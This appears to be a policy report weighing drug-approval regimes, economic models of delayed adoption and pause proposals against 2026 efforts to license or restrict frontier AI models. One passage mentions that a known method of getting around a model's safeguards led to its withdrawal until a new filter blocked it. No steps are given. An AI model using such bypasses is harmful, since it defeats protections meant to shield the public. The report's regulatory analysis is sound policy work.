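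When the harm can be stopped after a loss of 20, even a perfect test is not worth the wait. Adopting now is worth 16 and waiting is worth 9, because a government that waits gives up a period of benefits to avoid a fairly small risk. Waiting would be better only if the loss exceeded 90. Waiting without a test gives the worst result in the table. The value of a delay therefore comes from the irreversible harm it can prevent and from what people learn during it.

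### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption

Governments can also allow a technology in some sectors and not in others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be larger the more capable the technology has become.

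Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but each quiet year makes it less likely. If μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, and λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, then

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

A sector should switch to the new technology when its gain for the year exceeds μ × λ × η × L, where η is the chance that the sector could not switch back and L is the total future loss from being stuck. The sectors with the least potential for damage should switch first, and others should follow as confidence grows. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

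In the paper's numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, a disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive, and half the sectors would be stuck. The yearly damage is one to five times what a sector produces with the new technology. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of one falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If it improves by 3.8% a year, the best path takes almost 60.

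Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, but only if the damage it could do is large. They give two reasons. The damage would also grow faster, and when the future benefits are very large, a short delay loses only a small share of them. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

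The exact number of years deserves little weight. The example discounts the future at 4% a year, so a lasting loss counts for about 71 times its first-year size if it grows at 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows at 3.8%. Much of the longer delay comes from choosing a growth rate so close to the discount rate. The model also covers only the use of a new technology, because it assumes the technology improves at the same rate however few sectors adopt it. It therefore supports limiting where people use AI, but does not directly support a pause in training new models.

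Private companies would adopt the technology too quickly in this model, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. AI-made disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the possible damage. A simpler policy is a regulatory sandbox, which in this paper means letting low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and keeping it out of the most dangerous ones until a set date.

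### Gans's reply

In their model, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this as a simplification and leave learning through early use to future work. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this assumption "lab learning" and shows how much the results depend on it by comparing it with learning by doing, in which the chance of noticing a harm rises with use.

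Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 per period but has a 25% chance of also doing damage of 50 per period. On average it loses 2.5 in the first period, so a cautious government that considered only that period would refuse it. But if one period of full use would reveal any damage, and the government could then stop the technology, there is a 75% chance of a further benefit of 10 in the second period. The expected total over both periods is −2.5 + 7.5 = 5, so the government should accept the expected early loss to find out whether the technology is harmful.

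The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best level of adoption in the first period. An optimist is a planner who already expects the benefits to exceed the damage, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| How people learn | If adoption can be reversed | If adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less, pessimists may adopt more |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt less, pessimists do not change |

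Even when adoption is irreversible, a pessimist may do best to start with a little use and expand it if nothing goes wrong. Drug trials work in much this way. Researchers learn from the drug's use, but they observe it closely and start with a few dozen people before giving it to thousands. Gans lists drugs among the products that regulators can usefully screen before sale, because test results tend to hold in ordinary use.

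Screening is harder when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, gives as examples misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. In schools, AI might make students' work harder to assess and so discourage them, but over several years it might also give them better personal teaching. A short trial would probably detect only the harm, and could delay a product that was good for students overall.

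Gans is right that a delay is wasted if the harm appears only in use, but wide use does not guarantee learning either. Most eligible American patients were taking Makena, yet only a controlled trial showed that the drug did not help. Gans's argument is also much weaker for harms that are severe from the start, because the first evidence may be a disaster. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends an approach close to a staged regime, with small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them.

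A regulator may not know which kind of learning applies. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) looks for the rules that give the best guaranteed result however the learning happens. It arrives at a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on the amount of experimentation, which caps the damage if the experiments yield no useful information.

### The two errors of a regulator

A regulator can approve a bad product or refuse a good one. In a drug trial, these mistakes correspond to a Type I error, where a useless drug appears to work, and a Type II error, where a working drug appears useless. The usual limit on Type I errors is 2.5%. If the regulator lowers that limit without requiring larger trials, it will reject more good drugs. A larger trial can reduce both errors but usually takes longer, and patients who need the drug in the meantime are no better off than if the regulator had refused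 it.

The public can identify a child harmed by an approved drug, but not the patients whom a missing drug would have saved. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* quotes Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner in the 1970s, who said that Congress had held too many hearings about drug approvals to count, but that he could not find one about a failure to approve a drug. This gives officials a reason to be too cautious. However, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader told the Senate that pressure from the drug industry was a thousand times stronger than pressure from consumer groups, which would push officials toward approval.

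Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how a regulator should balance the risk of approving an ineffective drug against the risk of rejecting an effective one for 25 of the most lethal diseases. They used Bayesian decision analysis, which weights the harm from each error by its probability and picks the approval standard with the lowest expected harm. They based the harms on US data about the burden of each disease.

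The usual 2.5% threshold for the chance of approving an ineffective drug is too strict for some diseases and too lax for others. For pancreatic cancer, classed as a terminal illness with no existing therapy, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual level. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. A patient who will soon die without treatment loses relatively little by taking a useless drug and a great deal by missing one that works. Someone with a milder disease has more to lose from side effects.

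A threshold of 25% would let many ineffective drugs through. If 90 of every 100 drugs did not work, about 22 of those 90 would pass, compared with about two at the usual threshold. Companies might also bring weaker candidates to trial if the standard were lower. The analysis makes a good case for varying the standard by disease, but the exact figures depend on how one values the harms and how many candidates are likely to work.

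The FDA has since issued draft guidance on using Bayesian methods as the main basis for judging whether a drug is safe and effective. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the first design approach proposed in the draft still controls the Type I error rate. The agency already accepts weaker evidence for some serious diseases through accelerated approval, although it does not calculate a separate threshold for each disease.

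### What has delay cost in drug approval?

Economists have argued for fifty years about a 1962 US law that made drug approval much stricter. Before then, companies only had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. The law also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over tests on people.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that new drugs fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 law, Peltzman built a statistical model of the earlier years from prescription sales and spending on doctors. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the law.

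Patients might still have gained from the law if the drugs it kept off the market were useless. In that case, doctors would have learned from experience to stop prescribing the worst of the pre-1962 drugs, and sales of new drugs would have dropped within a few years of launch, but they barely did. Even on a pessimistic reading of the American Medical Association's drug ratings, the law saved patients at most $139 million a year on ineffective drugs. It cost them $300–400 million a year in lost benefits from good drugs and about $50 million from weaker price competition. Peltzman compared the net effect to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

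Gieringer (1985) sets out the main objections in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, published in the libertarian Cato Institute's journal. The decline began before the law took effect, and other countries saw a decline too. Companies may have become more careful on their own after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Drug sales are also a poor measure of health, since worthless patent medicines once made fortunes.

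The law probably caused a substantial part of the fall in new drugs, though not necessarily all of it. The decline began before 1962, but Peltzman's model accounts for nearly all of that early decline, which weakens the objection about timing. The decline abroad is stronger evidence against the claim that the law caused the entire fall. But US drug introductions also fell relative to Britain's, from 1.13 times as many in 1960–61 to only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

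The FDA told a Senate hearing in 1973 that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that deciding which drugs were important was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list did show a significant change. The senators asked him to name one valuable drug that Americans could not get. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, but would not argue the medical case for them.

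The history of beta blockers includes both kinds of error, releasing a harmful drug and delaying a beneficial one. Practolol had serious side effects, and Gieringer lists about 1,000 casualties in Britain. Another beta blocker, timolol, could prevent an estimated 6,500 to 10,000 American deaths a year from second heart attacks. The FDA approved this use in 1981, seven months after the decisive study was published. At that rate, earlier approval would have prevented roughly 4,000 to 5,800 deaths during those seven months.

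Gieringer also estimated that if all new drugs had arrived one year later, 37,000 to 76,000 more Americans would have died per decade. Each of the three largest foreign drug disasters of the 1960s might have caused as many as 10,000 deaths or serious injuries in the United States. These rough figures suggest that long delays do more harm than drug disasters. Gieringer estimated the drugs' share of the fall in deaths partly from conversations with experts, and assumed that a year's delay in approval postpones every benefit by a year. But doctors made little use of blood pressure drugs for more than a decade after the first approvals, so earlier approval might have saved fewer people than the calculation implies.

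Some critics still regard the 1962 law as a disaster. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes an article by Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who blame the law for "six decades of lost lives" and say it would have done little or nothing to prevent the original tragedy. They have a point, since an FDA medical officer had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law. But the manufacturer had still distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 American doctors as an experimental drug. About 20,000 patients took it, and ten babies were born with deformities as a result. The 1962 law addressed this problem by bringing experimental use under the FDA's control.

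Later evidence comes from laws that made the FDA review applications faster in return for fees from drug companies. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that the earlier access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years of life. Critics dispute that upper limit because of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew after studies linked it to heart attacks.

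If the estimate is even roughly right, it fits the worked example. The fees shortened the wait for a decision without removing the trials required before it, so patients received drugs sooner while regulators still had most of the evidence. A month in a queue delays a good drug as much as a month of trials does, but produces no evidence about the drug. *Peltzman Revisited* finds a much larger benefit from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020, which improved health and helped the wider economy. In a pandemic, each month of delay does far more harm than usual, so a regulator needs a stronger reason to wait.

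## How are these regimes used in the argument about slowing AI?

People who want to slow AI cite drug approval, data protection law and the halt on embryo editing as evidence that societies can hold back a valuable technology. Some of them also want to copy drug approval for AI models, which their opponents resist by citing the deaths that slow drug approval has caused. Both sides often use the comparison loosely. In May 2026 one adviser to President Trump likened a planned scheme for AI models to drug approval, and four weeks later another insisted that the finished order created nothing like it.

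### Evidence that restraint is possible

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) lists technologies that probably have great economic value but that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics. Drug approval, data protection and gene editing all appear on the list. Grace was responding to the many people who feared that AI might wipe out humanity but dismissed the idea of slowing it as futile or extreme.

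Grace writes that the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, even though it might make them more competitive and they never explicitly agreed to abstain. Complying with EU data rules and ethics review took perhaps more than half of the effort in a survey Grace had recently run.

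Economic pressure can also be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

These examples refute the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. They are weaker evidence that holding one back is wise. Grace accepts that some of the caution was probably excessive, and an opponent of regulation could cite the strep A ban just as well to argue against it. The examples also don't show that slowing AI would be easy, because AI already has a very large market, whereas embryo editing had few willing customers before 2025.

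The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It argued that society had "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies. A footnote listed human cloning, germline modification, gain-of-function research (which can make germs more dangerous) and eugenics. These are odd precedents for a six-month pause, because the halt on germline editing has no end date and countries that gave up eugenics did not plan to resume it.

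In October 2025 the same institute asked for a halt tied to conditions instead of a fixed period. Its Superintelligence Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. Daron Acemoglu, co-author of the model of gradual adoption, also signed.

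The two conditions closely resemble those of the 2015 gene-editing summit, which called for proof of safety and a broad consensus before anyone started a pregnancy with an edited embryo. But the summit supported laboratory research and restricted only clinical use, so scientists could edit embryos to find out how safe the method was. The Statement would halt development itself, so researchers would have to study weaker systems, which may behave differently, to establish that superintelligence is controllable.

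Neither text specifies who would judge whether developers have met the conditions. The Statement's signatories also disagree on whether it calls for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, presented it as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

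Public buy-in is no easier to measure for AI than for embryo editing. In a poll the institute published with the Statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. His figure seems to count everyone who did not support the status quo, but a person can want more regulation and still want their country to win the race.

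The policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the Statement gave no details of how to carry out a moratorium, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. The history of gene editing partly supports both views. Five years after the vague conditions of 2015, an international commission set out a detailed route to a first clinical use, but no international body is responsible for applying it.

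### Do moratoria end?

Matthew Barnett, a critic of proposals for a long AI pause, argued in 2023 that moratoria either end quickly or become indefinite bans. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments. But a 1958 halt on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963, and the bans on human cloning and germline editing show no sign of ending. Barnett expected an AI pause to become indefinite too, because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe.

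The pauses under data protection law also fit this pattern. OpenAI could meet most of the Italian authority's conditions within a month, so ChatGPT came back, while DeepSeek refused to cooperate and stayed blocked. No embryo researcher can yet meet the 2020 commission's demand for a test that covers every cell. These cases suggest that the length of an AI pause would depend heavily on whether developers could meet the condition for ending it.

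Barnett also thought that a lasting pause would probably require a worldwide police state, because falling costs would eventually let almost anyone train a powerful model. Jeffrey Heninger disputes this in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. In Heninger's slightly simplified example, the United States built no new nuclear power plants from 1978 until 2023 because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding requirements until new plants became uneconomical. The rest of the economy continued to grow, although someone told in 1978 that this halt was coming might have expected a nuclear war or an economic collapse.

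The American rules also seem to have slowed nuclear research elsewhere, since countries that still build plants use designs from before 1970. Heninger's explanation is that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities. If regulation destroys one of these centers of innovation, it does not usually re-form in another country. Copying an existing technology is much easier, so governments have more success preventing an invention than stopping its spread.

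Heninger concedes that AI researchers can work remotely and that anyone can send a finished model across a border. But at several stages of the chip supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, and authorities can track the computing power that leading models need. Cheaper training methods might change this, although Heninger expects them to arrive much more slowly if a long pause drives money and talent out of the field.

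Nuclear power is a good example of Barnett's hardening, since the restrictions lasted for decades without anyone setting an end date. The two writers disagree mainly about what it takes to keep such a restriction in place, and for periods of up to about 50 years the history supports Heninger's view. But Heninger's examples are mostly cases where restraint worked, so they cannot show how often it fails. One of them is a partial failure, because the Soviet Union signed treaties against biological weapons and went on developing them. The argument about clusters is also weaker for AI than for nuclear power, because China already has strong AI companies.

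### A design to copy

Supporters of approval rules doubt that voluntary promises will control AI companies. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* notes that companies have already broken some of their commitments. It quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who concluded that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies".

In 2023, Gary Marcus asked Congress for an FDA-like regime, among other measures. He wanted an agency to evaluate large-scale deployment and weigh the risks against the benefits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined the idea at much greater length. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote it, told Tech Policy Press which features of the FDA they wanted to keep. The FDA watches newer and riskier products more closely, stays in contact with the developer throughout, and has wide access to the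 developer's information. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer and tries to balance safety and efficacy with innovation.

Dunlop considered the burden of proof especially important. Britain's AI Safety Institute had early access to some models, but its staff had to find the dangers themselves. Under FDA-style rules, a company would have to show the regulator that its model was safe. Dunlop and Merlin Stein favoured a central regulator for general models, with existing agencies controlling the applications that other companies build on them.

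They also conceded that the FDA's method works mainly for risks that trials can reveal, and that a regulator that works closely with an industry may lose its independence. The agency's system also took about a century to develop, and Merlin Stein did not think there was that much time for AI.

The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* reports a discussion in January 2024 among former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists. One participant was Frank Pasquale, whose licensing proposal builds on data protection law. The memo calls an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor" and recommends asking which of the FDA's powers suit which part of the AI supply chain. Finished applications are the easiest for a regulator to check because they have a definite purpose. For general models, whose possible harms nobody can fully list in advance, the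 memo suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system.

The group also pointed out that the FDA asks both whether a drug is safe and whether it works. Debates about AI concentrate on harms, so companies rarely have to demonstrate the benefits they promise. This is a gap in most proposals. But the benefit of a general-purpose model is about as hard to define as its risk, so an efficacy test would again suit applications better than the models themselves.

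In a longer report, the AI Now Institute (2024) stresses the knowledge that drug approval has produced. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. An AI regulator could be useful in the same way even if it rarely refused a model, as long as companies needed its permission and had to supply evidence to get it.

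On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which companies would release certain new models once they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

*Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) explains that the draft leaked later that month did not much resemble the FDA. It was voluntary, and it gave the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, the power to test models in secret. Congress created the FDA as a civilian regulator. The public can comment on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. Secret tests would not give the public the kind of knowledge that Kapczynski credits drug approval with producing. Some secrecy might still be reasonable for a model that can break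 into computer systems, since a detailed report could help attackers.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs" but wants it regulated in the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Frontier models would need technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse a release. Amodei does not explain why aviation is a better guide than medicine. One attraction may be speed, but the Boeing 737 MAX passed its tests far sooner than a typical drug does, and its crashes are a reason for caution.

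Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, again used drug approval as a model for AI regulation in October, as Shibu (2026) reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. He told a podcast that a company cannot simply invent a drug and start selling it, but must first convince the FDA, which takes about a billion dollars of work. AI companies should have to do at least as much, he said, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Hinton does not want to stop AI and thinks nobody could, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He also signed the Superintelligence Statement, which would prohibit only the most extreme systems.

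Hinton guessed that the situation could become much worse within a year or two. A government could hardly build a full equivalent of the FDA in that time, so the urgency of his warning is a reason to start with something simpler. A billion-dollar test would also favour the largest developers, as the fixed costs of GDPR seem to have done.

### Stricter rules for AI, faster approval for drugs

Amodei asks for stricter control of AI and faster approval of drugs in the same essay. He argues that AI creates new dangers that arrive quickly and that nobody has experience handling, whereas medical regulators designed their procedures for a slower pace of invention and assume that most candidate drugs will fail. If AI produces many more candidates, and better ones, an approval process of seven or eight years could delay AI's main humanitarian benefit.

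Amodei therefore wants drug regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI methods in place of some experiments. Software might predict whether a compound is toxic, choose the dose for a trial or simulate part of a control group. Regulators would adopt each method once it worked. Amodei also wants more surrogate endpoints and more flexible forms of accelerated approval.

The two requests are consistent, because the case for waiting can be strong for one technology and weak for another. But they rest on a prediction about drugs that only trials can confirm. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), co-written by someone who has spent decades developing biological drugs, accepts that testing will become the slowest step once AI can find promising molecules quickly. But it argues that trials take years because "bodies are not computer models". Patients differ in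 age, genetics and earlier treatment, and a drug that looks good on a screen may have a dangerous side effect.

The record of accelerated approval also suggests caution about surrogate endpoints, since later trials of cancer drugs often failed to show that patients lived longer or better. As the essay notes, if AI makes drugs as effective as Amodei expects, companies should be able to show their effectiveness in smaller and quicker trials under the existing rules.

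### A warning about delay, capture and speech

Critics of an FDA for AI point to patients who die waiting for a drug to be approved. Neil Chilson, in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, calls them the "invisible graveyard". Gieringer made a similar case in the Cato Institute's journal in 1985, with estimates of the harm caused by delay. Chilson adds that a drug takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to registration, while an AI model often lasts only 10 to 15 months. AI is also a general tool with many safe uses, such as reading medical scans.

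The comparison of times overstates the effect of approval, because the figure for drugs includes finding the compound and testing it on patients. Even so, a review as long as the FDA's standard ten months would take up most of the life of a typical AI model. The delay would probably do less harm than in medicine, because people waiting for a new model can keep using the previous one, whereas a patient with an untreatable disease has nothing to take while the FDA decides.

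David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, is more worried about competition. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and could lose the race if it created an FDA for AI. A 90-day wait would equal a third to a half of that lead. But a company can keep training its next model while it waits to release the last one, so its lead in development might shrink by much less.

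People on both sides of the debate worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. AI Now's experts support strong regulation, but they criticise the FDA for relying on fees from drug companies and for regularly submitting its budgets to those companies. The fees also helped the agency review drugs faster. An AI regulator would face a similar choice about funding, but far fewer companies would be paying, so it might depend more on each one.

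The free speech objection has less to do with medicine. The White House science office said that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Language models produce text, so requiring permission to release one may raise constitutional questions that drug approval does not. AI Now's experts saw a related difficulty, because the FDA exercises control by deciding whether a company may market a drug. They suggested that a rule about selling AI might be safer under the First Amendment than one about marketing it.

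Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer prefer self-regulation and lawsuits to approval rules. Carpenter and Ezell reply that many industries already have both approval rules and liability, so the case for one does not refute the case for the other.

Trump signed the order on 2 June, and Sacks denied that it could become an FDA for AI, because it "expressly forbids" any new licensing regime. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026) also contrasted the voluntary review with the FDA's system. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) agreed that the order rules out mandatory permission, but saw the same section as a basis for a mandatory system. According to Görgen, Sacks had privately worried that voluntary reviews under the earlier draft might one day become compulsory.

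### Three tests of fit

Carpenter and Ezell identify the conditions that let approval regulation work for drugs. They then ask whether an AI regulator could define the product, observe the testing and enforce the rules.

A drug stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, so the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of patients who took it. Other companies keep modifying AI models, so a failure in one version may reveal little about another. A failed drug poses little risk in storage, but someone could steal and use an AI model that its developer never released. A regulator might therefore need to approve the training run as well as the finished model.

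AI developers are easier to identify than their products, because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. More companies deploy these models. They often know less about a model than its developer does, but can change its safeguards.

Drug regulators also know where to look for most kinds of harm. They have measured liver damage for decades and can estimate how likely it is. With AI, people may be unable to assign probabilities to the dangers they can list, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to regulators' tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

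A regulator must also be able to confirm that a company has run the required tests. Drug companies register their products before human trials, which involve hospitals and outside scientists. In banking, American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. AI companies face no comparable checks and have reasons to withhold information about their models.

Drug rules are easier to enforce than AI rules would be, because doctors and insurers help keep unapproved products off the market. A large training run uses so much computing power that data centre operators may notice it, but cheaper training would make runs easier to hide. Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules. That risk has not always led countries to weaken their own rules, since European drug regulators gradually became stricter and moved towards the American system.

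Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for an approval system for frontier AI may not exist yet. They see the main obstacles as enforcement and the lack of established ways to measure catastrophic risk. But they do not think these obstacles are permanent, because early drug regulation faced similar ones. The US drug law of 1906 let the government act only after a product was on sale. The present system needed decades of progress in pharmacology and statistics, as well as several public crises.

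Regulators could learn from lighter rules how to define models and check tests, which would help create the conditions that are missing for AI. Amodei gives a similar reason for Anthropic's earlier support of disclosure laws. The company had learned from its own voluntary policy that a rigid list of safety requirements can take up most of the effort and still miss the largest risks.

Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning gradually has a serious problem, because the worst harms from AI might be hard to recover from. Congress tightened the 1906 law only after the sulfanilamide poisonings. A government that plans to learn about AI the same way assumes the first disaster will be small enough to leave time to fix the rules.

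## Which staged controls on frontier AI exist or have been proposed?

No American law requires a developer to get permission before it trains, uses or releases a frontier AI model. But in June 2026 the US government used export controls to force two models off the market, and it persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of a third. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks, but they can release a model without its approval. Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model, and Anthropic has started to impose short waits on itself.

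### The June order and the forced withdrawal

Trump's executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) quotes a clause stating that this part of the order does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The FDA also has 30 days to review a first human trial, but it can forbid the trial. The order gives officials no power to forbid a release, so a developer can decline testing or ignore the results.

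Ten days later the government stopped two Anthropic models by other means. Anthropic had publicly launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to a news report that Perez cites, it had 90 minutes to act.

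The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company then trained a new filter that blocked the method. The government restored access in stages, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

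This episode is closer to Italy's emergency order against ChatGPT than to drug approval. Both authorities stopped a product that people were already using and let it return within weeks, after the company had changed it. The Italian authority published its conditions and deadlines, and the FDA must send a company written reasons for a clinical hold, but the American directive remains unpublished. The new filter turned out to be enough, though Anthropic could not have known that in advance from any published rule.

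OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request in late June, and released it more widely on 9 July. Perez writes that the company complied under protest. The request had no legal force and relied on voluntary testing agreements between AI companies and the government, the first of which date from August 2024. Drug trials also start with a few people, but researchers write down in advance what they will measure. Neither OpenAI nor the government published what results from the first users would justify a wider release.

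### Licensing in practice?

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, even though the order disclaims one. A company that has seen the government remove one competitor's models and delay another's has good reason to consult officials before its next launch.

Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) makes a similar case in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* and calls the process "a licensing system in disguise". Londoño mainly objects that there is no public standard for what makes a model too dangerous to release, or what would make it safe enough. Londoño dislikes the FDA's system too, but notes that the FDA has to decide on technical grounds through an established process. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate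 in private. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

Londoño also expects the government to retaliate against companies that refuse the voluntary tests. Anthropic's case is weak evidence for this, because the company says it had worked with officials to test the model and had received assurances that it was safe. The case suggests that taking part in the tests does not protect a company.

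The American scheme is still not approval regulation. The government has found a way to refuse a model, but no federal law requires the tests or ties a refusal to their results. Companies therefore have less reason to run expensive experiments, since they cannot know which results would count. Anthropic, one of the companies affected, accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a statute and through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Londoño, a critic of regulation, also wants Congress to set the rules.

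*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced in October, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act leaves most decisions before release to the developer. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the code and California's law both base reporting deadlines on the severity of the incident, while New York's law gives developers 72 hours.

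The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The scheme closely resembles GDPR, because the developer first judges its own safeguards and the authority can step in later. Unlike a data protection authority, the Commission can evaluate a model for dangerous abilities.

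The table compares the controls that governments have used so far.

| Control | Checkpoint | Who decides | Evidence | Exit condition | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days before release | The developer | Voluntary government tests | None | The FDA's 30-day review, without the power to refuse |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | After release | Commerce Department | A way around the safeguards | None published in advance | An emergency data protection order |
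| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Before wide release | OpenAI, at the government's request | None published | None published | Early drug trials, without a published plan |
| EU AI Act | Throughout the model's life | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | The developer's tests and risk assessment | None before release; after an order, compliance | GDPR's impact assessment |

### What the companies have asked for

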